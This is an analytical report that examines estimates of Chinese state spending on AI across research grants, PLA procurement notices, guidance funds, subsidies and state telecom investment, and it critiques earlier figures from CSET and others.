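A US government commission on AI said in November 2019 that China was investing more in AI than the US. A month later, the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* noted that CSET's estimate, if accurate, would undercut an assumption behind calls for more American spending. Acharya and Arnold concluded that Chinese spending in 2018 was of the same order of magnitude as planned US spending for FY2020.

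### Classifying grants automatically

Both studies covered one year and a few programmes, partly because reading project descriptions is slow. Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) tested a faster method for the OECD in *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*. The work was a pilot for Fundstat, a database of government-funded research projects. They began with two existing lists of AI terms and used software to find other words that appear in similar contexts in AI journals and grant databases. They then removed the most ambiguous terms and divided the rest into two groups. One "core" term, such as "computer vision", was enough to mark a project as AI. Terms with a second meaning, such as "neural network", which can also refer to brain cells, counted only if at least two of them appeared.

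They applied this list to 13 funding bodies in eight countries and the EU, but not in China. According to the OECD's summary, *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, AI funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. Part of this seventeenfold increase came from funders whose data began after 2001. Among funders with data for the whole period from 2008 to 2018, the total rose about fourfold, from $525 million to $2.2 billion.

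The method could also help measure research that governments do not want to publish in detail. The OECD can send its code to an agency, which runs it on confidential records and returns only the totals. The agency would still have to agree, and outsiders would have to trust that it had included all its projects.

How well such methods work depends on the texts and on who decides the right answer. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in US federal grantmaking, searched grant announcements for AI terms and found 633 announcements containing them, but a manual review showed that only 407 were about AI. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) compared a keyword search of research papers with labels a language model assigned from the full text. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026)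 tested keywords and a language model on 959 Indian grant proposals, though the task was to judge whether a proposal fitted a funding call, not whether it was about AI.

| Method | Texts | Who decided the right answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | US grant announcements | Human reviewers | 64% | – |
| Keywords | Research papers | A language model | 79% | 62% |
| Keywords | Indian grant proposals | Selection committee | 69% | 79% |
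| Language model | Indian grant proposals | Selection committee | 61% | 46% |

In the study of research papers, the keyword search found 10,946 AI papers and the language model found 14,004, so the keyword total was 22 percent too low if the model's count was correct. If the search behind CSET's estimate of 3.1 percent for the science foundation missed the same proportion, the true share would have been about 4 percent. This correction is small compared with the fivefold effect of the definition.

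The Indian results are a reason not to assume that a newer method is better. The committee selected 323 proposals, the keyword method 370 and the language model 244, and the model missed more than half of the committee's choices. Nagarajappa and colleagues had set the model up to be conservative, with rules that excluded proposals containing certain phrases, so a different prompt might have done much better. Language models can agree fairly well with people on a well-defined subject. In *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, a model sorted grants on blood clots in veins. Its agreement with two human reviewers was 0.71, compared with 0.95 between the reviewers themselves, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

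AI is harder to define, and here too the definition can affect the estimate more than the choice of method. Le, Morrison and colleagues (2026), in *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023*, used NIH's own AI category and found $2.3 billion in AI funding in FY2023, or 4.7 percent of the agency's budget. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, used a language model to classify 58,746 projects from FY2025. It marked 9,363, or 15.9 percent, as having a substantive role for AI. Multiplying that number by the projects' average award of $675,129 gives $6.3 billion.

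This figure is more than the $4.2 billion that NITRD reports for AI research at all federal agencies that year, probably because it includes the full cost of projects in which AI is only a tool, as Stanford HAI's grant total does. Real growth explains some of the difference from FY2023. NIH's AI category almost quadrupled in the four years to FY2023. At that pace, it would have reached about $4.5 billion by FY2025, and the broader test would account for the remaining $1.8 billion or so.

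Another option is to train a classifier on researchers' own labels. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025) did this for Fundstat in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, using researchers' judgements of how their work relates to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The same could be done for AI, although researchers who benefit from the AI label may apply it too freely.

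In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) identified AI papers with a classifier trained on researchers' labels, or with a keyword query if the papers were in Chinese, and identified their funders from the acknowledgements. In 600 groups of closely linked papers that were mostly about AI, 256,526 papers credited the Chinese science foundation and 22,984 credited the US National Science Foundation. The Chinese figure is about 6 percent of all papers in the data crediting the foundation, twice the highest share that CSET found for AI in the foundation's grant money.

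These counts cannot be converted into spending. One grant may lead to many papers, a paper may credit several funders, and AI papers may cost less than papers that need a laboratory. Rahkovsky and colleagues also warned that missing acknowledgements prevent direct comparisons between funders. The counts still suggest that 1 percent is too low for the foundation's AI share if AI includes applications in other fields.

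### Newer budgets and the old ceiling

China's science foundation had a budget of 42.8 billion yuan ($6 billion) in 2023, according to Luong's (2024) *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. That is 39 percent more than the 30.7 billion of 2018, or growth of about 7 percent a year. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 170 billion yuan ($23.8 billion). Luong describes both sums as money for basic research, but the academy's figure is 2.6 times what the finance ministry counted as all public basic research spending in 2018, so it probably covers the academy's whole budget. Total Chinese research spending, including that of companies, passed 3 trillion yuan in 2022, up 10 percent from 2021.

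No one seems to have repeated CSET's calculation for a later year, so the 2023 and 2026 figures in this table are projections from its range. They assume that spending on public research, including presumed defence research, grew by 10 percent a year, because the aim is to test an upper limit. They use Luong's exchange rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
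| Public research, including presumed defence | 622bn yuan | 1,000bn yuan | 1,330bn yuan |
| AI research, with CSET's 2018 shares | $2.0bn–8.4bn | $3bn–13bn | $4bn–17bn |
| AI research, if those shares have doubled | – | $6bn–26bn | $8bn–35bn |

A doubling of the AI shares is plausible. Acharya and Arnold found that the foundation's AI grants roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018, before today's large language models existed. In December 2023 the foundation announced a special programme for basic research on generative AI, though it planned to fund only six projects. The growth at NIH also shows that AI's share of a research budget can rise quickly even when the budget itself is rising slowly.

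CSET's ceiling of about $10 billion therefore still holds for 2018 but not for 2026. China could now be spending $20 billion a year on public AI research, but only if budgets have grown fast and AI's shares of research funding are well above the middle of CSET's range. A total between $5 billion and $15 billion seems more likely under a broad definition, and a US-style count of projects mainly about AI would be much lower. Spending of $70 billion remains very unlikely, because AI would have to receive more than a third of all public research money even in the 2026 projection.

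## Chinese military procurement notices

Grants for scientific research don't show what China's armed forces buy, so analysts use the notices that the PLA and China's state-owned arms companies publish when they look for suppliers. In the best-known estimate, the CSET researchers Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) concluded in *Harnessed Lightning* that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment. They extrapolated that figure from contracts with listed prices totaling only $49 million.

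### What each kind of notice shows

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 notices published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. The notices come from different stages of a purchase, so one project can have several. The last column shows the share marked confidential or secret, calculated from their counts.

| Notice | What it shows | Number | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A need that a unit wants to fill | 5,620 | 52% |
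| Inquiry | A request for prices | 12,931 | 5% |
| Bid solicitation | An invitation to compete for a contract | 10,691 | 30% |
| Award | The chosen supplier, often with a price | 21,086 | 12% |
| Modification or annulment | A change to an earlier notice, or its withdrawal | 2,845 | 25% |
| Other | – | 13,034 | 48% |

Requirements, inquiries and solicitations are evidence of demand, but some never lead to a contract. An award is the closest Chinese equivalent of an obligation in US contract data, but it doesn't show that the supplier delivered anything or that the product worked.

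Classified notices make up about half of the requirements but only an eighth of the awards, so much of the secret work that units ask for seems to disappear from the record before anyone announces a winner. A count based on public awards, like the one behind the $1.6 billion figure, will miss most of that work.

### How CSET reached $1.6 billion

Fedasiuk and colleagues used 18,354 public awards for equipment, ranging from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete combat drones. They searched the contract names for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "automatic" and "learning", and found 523 matches. Many were irrelevant; the Chinese word for "learning", for example, appears in contracts for military education as well as in "machine learning". After checking the names and descriptions, they removed 180 contracts and kept 343, so the keyword search alone had a precision of 66 percent.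 The 343 contracts were 1.9 percent of the public awards.

They then needed a total to apply this share to. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with a published breakdown, 41 percent of the budget went to equipment. If that share had not changed, the equipment budget was about $86 billion, and 1.9 percent of it is $1.6 billion. (The budget is for 2021 and the contracts are from 2020, but one year's budget growth makes little difference here.)

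Only 205 of the 343 contracts listed a price. The cheapest was an alarm system for $1,300, and the most expensive was a platform for managing drone data, for $3 million. The average was $240,000, for a total of about $49 million. A note in the study gives the same total as 3.5 billion yuan, but the correct figure must be about 350 million.

### A share of contracts is not a share of money

The estimate is 33 times the $49 million in listed prices. Part of the gap exists because 138 contracts had no listed price and the notices cover only eight months. If the unpriced contracts cost as much on average as the others, and the PLA kept buying at the same pace all year, the visible AI contracts would be worth about $123 million a year, which is still only one-thirteenth of the published estimate.

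The rest of the gap comes from treating AI's share of contracts as its share of spending. That works only if the average AI contract costs as much as the average purchase in the equipment budget, which also covers warships and fighter aircraft. At the 2020 pace, there would be about 27,500 public awards a year. If they accounted for the whole $86 billion, the average contract would be worth $3.1 million, compared with $240,000 for an AI contract. Either AI contracts are much cheaper than the rest, which would make 1.9 percent far too high, or most equipment money goes to purchases that never appear in the public notices, and the AI share of those purchases is unknown. Both are probably true to some extent.

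A supplier group's share of contracts can differ widely from its share of the money. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a later CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), examined suppliers that had won at least two AI contracts from the PLA. It found that companies reporting no state ownership won about half of the priced contracts but only 26 percent of the money, while state-owned enterprises won 27 percent of the contracts and 63 percent of the money. Using the share of contracts to estimate the private companies' share of the money would overstate it by a factor of almost two.

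The PLA's five service branches at the time, such as the Navy and the Air Force, issued only 3,726 of the 18,354 awards. Most of the others came from state-owned arms companies, and some from military academies, research institutes and regional commands. When an arms company buys a sensor for a drone, the PLA pays for it later as part of the finished drone, so these companies' purchases may be a poor guide to how the PLA divides its budget. AI made up 5.0 percent of the service branches' awards, compared with 1.1 percent of the other awards.

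This table repeats the calculation with different assumptions, using the same $86 billion except in the last row.

| Assumption | AI share | Yearly estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.9% | $1.6bn |
| Only contracts from the five service branches | 5.0% | $4.3bn |
| Only contracts from other buyers | 1.1% | $0.9bn |
| No drones or other autonomous vehicles | 1.2% | $1.0bn |
| AI contracts cost half as much as others | 0.9% | $0.8bn |
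| Visible AI contracts only, for a full year | – | $0.12bn |

### Whether $1.6 billion is a floor

Fedasiuk and colleagues describe $1.6 billion as a floor, so true spending is probably higher. They argue that the PLA's most expensive AI projects are likely to be classified, and that much of the money for a new technology goes to research, which their figure leaves out. The official defence budget also omits some military spending. The search would miss an AI-guided missile if the contract's name contained none of the 14 terms.

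But there are other reasons, besides the low price of AI contracts, to think the figure is too high. The researchers deliberately used a broad definition of AI and kept most contracts for "intelligent" equipment, including ready-made drones and automatic weather monitoring. Some of their example contracts look doubtful, such as one for a "power amplifier and smart pressurizer" and another for the "autonomous and controllable transformation" of a software management system. In Chinese policy documents, "autonomous and controllable" usually means free of dependence on foreign technology, so the second contract probably had nothing to do with autonomy.

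AI may also be overrepresented in the public notices. McFaul and colleagues explain that the PLA has traditionally bought its major weapons from state-owned companies, usually without competition. It has more reason to advertise when it wants software or small drones from commercial companies it has not worked with before. If so, AI's share of the secret purchases could be well below 1.9 percent, even if they include the largest AI projects.

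The $1.6 billion is therefore a rough central guess, and the only firm minimum is the $49 million in listed prices. Spending on AI equipment in 2020 could plausibly have been anywhere from a few hundred million dollars to about $4 billion. The notices make a figure in the tens of billions very unlikely, since AI would then have taken more than a tenth of the equipment budget.

### Whether China matched US military spending on AI

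CSET summarised the finding by calling the PLA's investment in AI "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". For this comparison, Fedasiuk and colleagues put Chinese spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. The lower figure is a minimum for equipment, while the upper figure is Acharya and Arnold's ceiling for defence AI research in 2018. Because the two figures measure different kinds of spending, they do not form a single range.

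Analyses of the Pentagon's 2020 research and procurement budgets put US spending at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese figure includes autonomous systems, so the fair comparison is with the US total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. On that basis the US probably spent more, and the ranges barely overlap. Without vehicles, the Chinese estimate falls to about $1.0 billion, which is within the US range for AI alone but still excludes Chinese research.

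Lower Chinese prices narrow the gap, though by less than Fedasiuk and colleagues suggest. They write that the yuan has more than four times the purchasing power of the dollar, but they probably misread a statistic that about four yuan buy in China what one dollar buys in the US. At the exchange rate of about seven yuan to the dollar, money would go roughly 1.7 times as far in China. Military equipment prices may also not follow the general price level.

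Rough parity in 2020 is therefore possible, but the evidence is too weak to rank the two countries. The claim became stronger as it spread. CSET's note on a South China Morning Post article describes the finding as showing that China's military "could be investing more" in AI than the United States.

### AI contracts in 2023 and 2024

McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI-related awards in notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a long list of Chinese terms to find notices that might involve AI. They then classified each notice twice, once by applying further keyword lists to its title and once with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model. They accepted the result if the two classifications agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

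However, nobody reviewed a notice if both methods made the same mistake. Such mistakes are likely because both tests were so broad that an ordinary database project could pass them. The title keywords that counted as AI included "data", "server", "simulation" and "analysis". The definition given to the model covered data collection and any hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI systems.

Of the 2,857 awards, 2,090 had prices, totaling $535.5 million. The average was about $256,000, close to the 2020 average. The researchers lacked a set of notices from January to April 2023, so they measured growth by comparing May to December 2023 with the same months in 2024. The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 to 1,249. The study gives 16 percent, perhaps because the researchers divided the increase by the 2024 count instead of the 2023 count. The total value rose 12.5 percent, from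 $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so the average value per award fell slightly.

Even this growth in value is fragile. Subtracting the two eight-month periods from the full dataset leaves 569 awards from the first four months of each year. They make up 20 percent of the awards but 35 percent of the money ($189.5 million). A few large contracts probably account for this, and the growth rate could be considerably different if one or two of them had been awarded in the other months.

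It would be a mistake to compare the $535.5 million with the earlier $1.6 billion and conclude that Chinese spending had collapsed. The newer figure adds up listed prices over almost two years, while the older one is an extrapolation to the whole equipment budget for one year. The right comparison is with the $49 million:

| Eight-month period | AI awards | Sum of listed prices |
|---|---|---|
| April–November 2020 | 343 | $49m |
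| May–December 2023 | 1,039 | $163m |
| May–December 2024 | 1,249 | $183m |

Both the number of visible awards and their value rose more than threefold between 2020 and 2024. Some of the increase is probably real growth, but the newer study also used many more keywords and a broader definition. The buyers differ too, since PLA units issued most of the newer notices and state-owned arms companies issued many of the older ones.

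The newer figures can support a rough minimum for 2024. Listed prices for that year total between $183 million and $373 million, where the higher figure assumes that all the money from the first four months of both years belongs to 2024. If unpriced awards cost the same on average as priced ones, visible AI contracts were worth about $250 million to $510 million that year. McFaul and colleagues did not scale their total up to the whole military budget. They also gave no count of all PLA awards, so the 1.9 percent figure cannot be updated from their study.

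### What the notices are good for

Procurement notices are much better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it spends. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Many requests sought ways to find submarines and ships or to track satellites, which suggests that the PLA wants to counter American strengths at sea and in space. One unit asked for a system that could collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages and use them to make deepfakes. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

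Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were for trials or prototypes. They could not tell whether the projects produced anything the PLA later used. They chose not to count requests by task because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. In requests about tracking satellites, for example, "algorithm" might mean AI or ordinary orbital calculations.

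Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests from the same two years does not give a success rate. The requests include early announcements of purchasing plans as well as formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once. Some awards are missing from the data, and the PLA may never have published others.

The notices also identify suppliers. In the 2025 study, 1,560 organisations won at least one AI contract. Among state-owned companies, China Electronics Technology Group won the most, with 90. Among companies without declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital, which specialises in speech and language software, won the most, with 20. Ownership is less certain than the contract counts, because McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own disclosures and expected many to have hidden or informal ties to the state.

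Suppliers matter for estimates of state spending because the PLA can use technology that others paid to develop. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 CSET article by McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests for systems built on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. A contract to install such a model may be cheap, and its price will not include the cost of training it. Small contracts can therefore provide more AI capability than their value suggests.

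McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a negligible number compared with a data centre that has tens of thousands. In July 2024 another unit sought time on a supercomputer with older Nvidia chips. These requests are good evidence that some units want American chips despite export controls, but, as McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge, they do not show how many chips the PLA has.

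Private companies also sell data of this kind. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records. It counts 1,617 notices since 2020 with either of two Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligent" in the title. The ratio of these two numbers is not a useful measure of AI's importance. It is 0.2 percent, a tenth of the share in *Harnessed Lightning*, but the larger number may include records from before 2020, and the two-word search misses drones and most algorithms. The search also picks up "smart" security systems for military buildings. Datenna sorts the notices into themes such as training and combat systems but does not estimate spending.

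### Whether access to the records is shrinking

Older notices have become harder to check. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are "no longer accessible online". They quote the requests without identifying individual sources, both for this reason and because the documents are sensitive. CSET did release the raw award data behind *Harnessed Lightning*, so other researchers could test its classification contract by contract.

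New notices were still appearing well after the period covered by the 2026 study. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, published in the previous six months on a platform run by the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick's collection extends into 2026. In November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two US House committees cited procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run Chinese AI models for a command system.

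The PLA still publishes procurement notices, but researchers increasingly depend on copies saved before the notices disappear. CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes CSET's collection as an "in-house dataset". Researchers without a similar archive cannot easily tell whether a drop in notices means that the PLA bought less AI, published less about it or removed pages before anyone copied them.

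## Chinese state investment funds, subsidies and state-owned companies

The largest sums reported as Chinese government spending on AI come from guidance funds, state banks and state-owned companies. Much of this money belongs to other investors, takes years to reach a company or may return to the state. The announced totals are therefore far higher than the government's annual spending on AI.

### How a guidance fund raises and invests money

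A central or local government body announces a guidance fund with a target size and promises to pay part of it. Fund managers raise the rest from companies, banks and other investors. According to Colvin and colleagues, the managers generally have to do this before the government adds its share. To attract these investors, the government caps its own return, though it still loses its money if the fund's investments fail. The fund then buys shares in companies or passes money to smaller funds that do.

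*Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (Shanghai government, 2026) reports that three city funds chose 17 smaller funds to back in January 2026, including six in AI. The city funds planned to invest 4.71 billion yuan ($677 million) in the smaller funds, which had a combined size of 22.89 billion yuan. Reporting the larger figure as city spending would overstate it almost fivefold.

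Governments usually supply 20 to 30 percent of the money a fund aims to raise, according to Luong, but many of the "private" investors are state-owned enterprises and state banks. The state as a whole can therefore provide nearly all the money. In the first national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, at least 95 percent of the capital belonged to state bodies, including the finance ministry, the national tobacco company and the telecom operator China Mobile.

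A government's share of the money a fund raises can also be larger than its share of the fund's target. Suppose a city promises 25 billion yuan toward a 100 billion yuan target and pays in full, but the fund raises only a third of the target. The city has then supplied 25 billion of about 33 billion yuan, or 75 percent.

Many fundraising targets are unrealistic. One fund in Hubei province aimed to attract 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's yearly economic output. Funds can also be slow to invest the money they raise. Colvin and colleagues describe a 72 billion yuan fund, set up in mid-2016, that was keeping almost nine-tenths of its capital in financial products a year and a half later instead of investing it in companies. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that 2,023 guidance funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan by the end of 2024, against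 targets of 10.39 trillion. The 6.44 trillion includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid in.

Some investments also work more like loans. Wang reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock market listing. The final cost to the public depends on how much of this money companies can repay.

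### CSET's estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold left guidance funds out of their estimate of Chinese AI research and estimated them separately. They listed 48 large funds that seemed to focus on AI or other advanced technology, then reduced the funds' targets in steps.

| Step | Assumption | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the targets of the 48 funds | – | $628bn |
| Count only money raised by late 2018 | At most a third | $209bn |
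| Count only money invested in 2018 | A fifth | $40bn |
| Count only investments in AI | 5–20% | $2bn–8bn |
| Count only the government's own share | A quarter to three-quarters | $0.5bn–6bn |

The last row, which is not part of their estimate, uses the shares from the example above to separate the government's money from other investors' money.

Acharya and Arnold chose generous assumptions because they wanted an upper limit. They took the annual spending rate of one-fifth from the Big Fund, which invested unusually fast, while most guidance funds plan to spend over as long as ten years. If the funds spent a tenth a year, the AI figure would fall to between $1 billion and $4 billion. The fourfold range comes entirely from the funds' AI share, which Acharya and Arnold had no data on and assumed was about twice the share in research programmes.

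Colvin and colleagues also used total funding for AI start-ups to set an upper limit on what guidance funds contributed. These start-ups raised about $20 billion worldwide in 2018, and Chinese companies received 29 percent of such funding, or about $6 billion. Two other sources gave similar totals. This money came from all investors, so guidance funds cannot have supplied more than $6 billion of it.

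This $6 billion limit is lower than the top of CSET's range, but the two estimates cover different companies. Acharya and Arnold noted that guidance funds often invest in large, established companies or in industrial parks. A count of start-up funding would miss those investments, so $6 billion is a poor limit for the whole industry, though a good one for AI start-ups.

Similar steps give a low estimate of what Tianjin's 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) AI fund might spend in a year. Colvin and colleagues found that the fund seemed to focus mostly on robotics and reserved 30 percent of its money for smart manufacturing and modernising older industries. Leaving out that 30 percent reduces the total to $10.5 billion. A fund of the same size in Shanghai opened in 2019 with only a tenth of its target. If Tianjin's fund also raised only a tenth of the $10.5 billion and invested it over eight years,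 the usual life of a guidance fund, it would spend about $130 million a year, less than 1 percent of the announced $15 billion. The true figure could be several times higher, because Shanghai's fund may have raised more later.

### Why investment records give larger sums

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) reported much larger sums in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They used investment databases and company registration records to trace money from 1,863 government funds to the companies that received it. They put the funds' total at $912 billion and found that $184 billion had gone to 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

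Seventy-three percent of the money passed through other funds before reaching its final recipient. Beraja and colleagues traced investments through up to four layers to avoid counting the same money more than once. If a national fund gives 1 billion yuan to a provincial fund, which gives it to a city fund, an analyst who adds up all three will count 3 billion.

They define AI companies very broadly. They searched the business descriptions in China's company register for 13 terms, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation" as well as "machine learning", and counted about 1.4 million companies as AI firms. A maker of factory equipment could qualify because its description mentions automation, and everything the funds invested in it would count as AI investment. Fewer than 1 percent of the 1.4 million companies received any money from the funds, although SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital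 and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study, describes the money as going to all of them.

The yearly average depends heavily on the period chosen. Over all 24 years, $184 billion averages $7.7 billion a year, which is within CSET's range. But government funds invested little in AI before 2015, and over ten years the same sum averages about $18 billion a year.

| Estimate | All investments per year | AI share | AI investments per year |
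|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2018 | $40bn | 5–20% | $2bn–8bn |
| CSET's total with the economists' AI share | $40bn | 23% | $9bn |
| Beraja and colleagues, over ten years | $91bn | 20% | $18bn |

(The economists report an AI share of 23 percent, but $184 billion is 20 percent of $912 billion. The difference probably arises because they could not trace all the money to a company.)

The broader definition explains most of the gap at the low end of CSET's range. The number of funds explains most of the gap at the high end, since CSET examined 48 funds and the economists examined almost 1,900. The economists' average of $18 billion a year is three times what all investors put into Chinese AI start-ups in 2018, so many of the companies they count as AI must not be classified that way in start-up databases.

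Some of the $912 billion may be money the funds had not yet invested. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as investment over a decade and in another as the funds' total capital. The figure is close to the $895 billion in commitments that Wang gives for the end of 2024, and both draw on data from the company Zero2IPO. If the $184 billion also includes uninvested commitments, the funds invested less than that in AI companies.

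The study was designed to compare government investors with private ones, and it is better evidence for that. Among AI companies that received both government and private money, 71 percent got government money first. State funds may therefore influence more investment than they pay for, but the private money that follows is not government spending.

State-backed funds probably invest $5 billion to $15 billion a year in AI today, under a broad definition. CSET's figure is too low for this purpose because it covers few funds and is eight years old, while the economists' average includes too many companies with little connection to AI.

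### National funds since 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) to invest in young companies working on anything from computing power to robots. All of its money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, according to TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift*. That phase has 344 billion yuan from the finance ministry, six large state banks and other state bodies. Adding the two funds to get 404 billion would count the 60 billion twice.

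The Big Fund's first phase took three and a half years to invest 61 percent of its money, or about 17 percent a year. At that pace, the AI fund would invest about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) a year.

A 100 billion yuan national venture capital fund followed later in 2025. It supports three regional funds of roughly 30 billion to 47 billion yuan each, which support smaller ones. The government hopes this will draw 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors. A news report could accurately give any of these amounts, but they overlap, so adding them together would count some money more than once. The fund also covers quantum technology, medicines and other fields, so only part of its money will go to AI.

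State-owned companies have their own 51 billion yuan fund for strategic industries, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025). About 15 billion yuan of that is from the state investment company that manages the fund. It has five years to invest the money, so the average would be about 10 billion yuan a year across all the industries it covers.

State investors now take part in large AI deals. Among the companies that Fortune (2026) lists as state-backed, Moonshot AI raised $700 million in January 2026 and StepFun reportedly raised $717 million. Private investors joined some of these deals, so the full amounts are not state money. Still, the two deals raised $1.4 billion in about a month, which suggests that the bottom of CSET's 2018 range is now too low.

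### Loans, vouchers and cheap electricity

China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* names lending by the state-dominated banking system as one of four main sources of AI finance in 2025. Borrowers have to repay these loans, so the amount lent shouldn't be counted as spending. If state banks lent AI companies 100 billion yuan at 2 percentage points below the market rate, the yearly subsidy would be 2 billion yuan, plus any losses on bad loans. The announced figure would be the 100 billion yuan, while the cost to the state might never appear in a budget.

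Direct grants are easier to count and often smaller. Luong describes a programme for "Little Giants", small companies in industries the government considers important. The central government offered them 10 billion yuan in grants and subsidies between 2021 and 2025, or 2 billion yuan a year. Only some of the recipients were AI companies.

Local governments also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill when it rents computing power. Adding these vouchers to other spending can count the same computing power more than once. For example, a state telecom company might build a data centre with money from a government bond, and a start-up might then use a city voucher to rent chips there. An analyst who added up the bond, the construction cost and the voucher would overcount, because the bond money paid for the construction and the voucher pays for the use of chips already counted.

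Some provinces offer cheaper electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips. Governments rarely publish the total cost, but data on electricity use can put an upper limit on it. Goldman Sachs expected China's data centres to reach 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. If a tenth of this capacity ran day and night and qualified for a discount of 0.2 yuan (about 3 cents) per kilowatt-hour, the subsidy would cost about 5 billion yuan ($0.75 billion) a year. Even if every data centre qualified, the cost would be about $7.5 billion a year.

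Other government help is harder to value in money. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* cites a list from the credit rating agency Moody's that includes land, tax incentives and faster project approvals. A faster approval can save a company a lot of money without costing the government anything.

### The state telecom companies

China's three big telecom operators, all state-owned, are cutting their total investment but spending more on computing. These are their plans for 2026, mostly from Ning, in *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*:

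| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Computing share | Computing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 136.6bn yuan | 28% | 37.8bn yuan |
| China Unicom | About 50bn yuan | About 35% | About 17.5bn yuan |
| China Telecom | 73bn yuan | 25–35% (assumed) | 18bn–26bn yuan |
| Total | About 260bn yuan | 28–31% | 73bn–81bn yuan |

China Telecom's share is an assumption. The company spent about a quarter of its 2025 budget on computing, and Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) reports that it planned a sharp increase in AI computing in 2026. The three companies together would spend about $11 billion on computing. This is an upper estimate of their AI investment, because some of it will pay for ordinary cloud services. Counting all their capital spending would give more than three times as much, most of it for phone and internet networks.

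These companies may soon have much more government money to build with. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, mainly from government bonds and state funds. State companies would run most of the centres. The total excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

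Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objected that officials had given the same figure in January 2025. At that time it was a projection of the total investment a national data infrastructure programme would bring about, not a promise of government money. Both accounts could be right if officials later decided to pay for most of the programme with public funds. But Bloomberg's sources said the plan was still at an early stage. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that the planning agency said in July that it expected computing investment to reach 4 trillion yuan by 2030, with most of the money coming from companies. The 2 trillion yuan should therefore not count as public spending until the government issues the bonds or assigns the money.

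### What the banks' estimates count

In 2025 Bank of America predicted that China's capital spending on AI would reach 600 billion to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 billion to $98 billion), Fintech News Hong Kong reported. According to Tech Wire Asia, up to 400 billion yuan of this would come from the government and 172 billion from big internet companies, with telecom operators and special bonds making up the rest. At 400 billion yuan, the government's share would be 57 to 67 percent of the total.

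These categories may overlap because telecom operators are spenders, while special bonds are a source of government funding. A data centre that an operator builds with bond money could belong in either category. It is also unclear why bonds are separate from government investment.

The 400 billion yuan may come from the official projection that Trivium China describes, because 2 trillion yuan over five years is exactly 400 billion a year, though the match could be a coincidence. If the projection is the source, the figure includes investment by companies and overstates government spending. If China's declared public research spending grew by 10 percent a year from 2018, 400 billion yuan would have been almost half of it in 2025. The government could have spent this much only by drawing heavily on other budgets or on borrowing.

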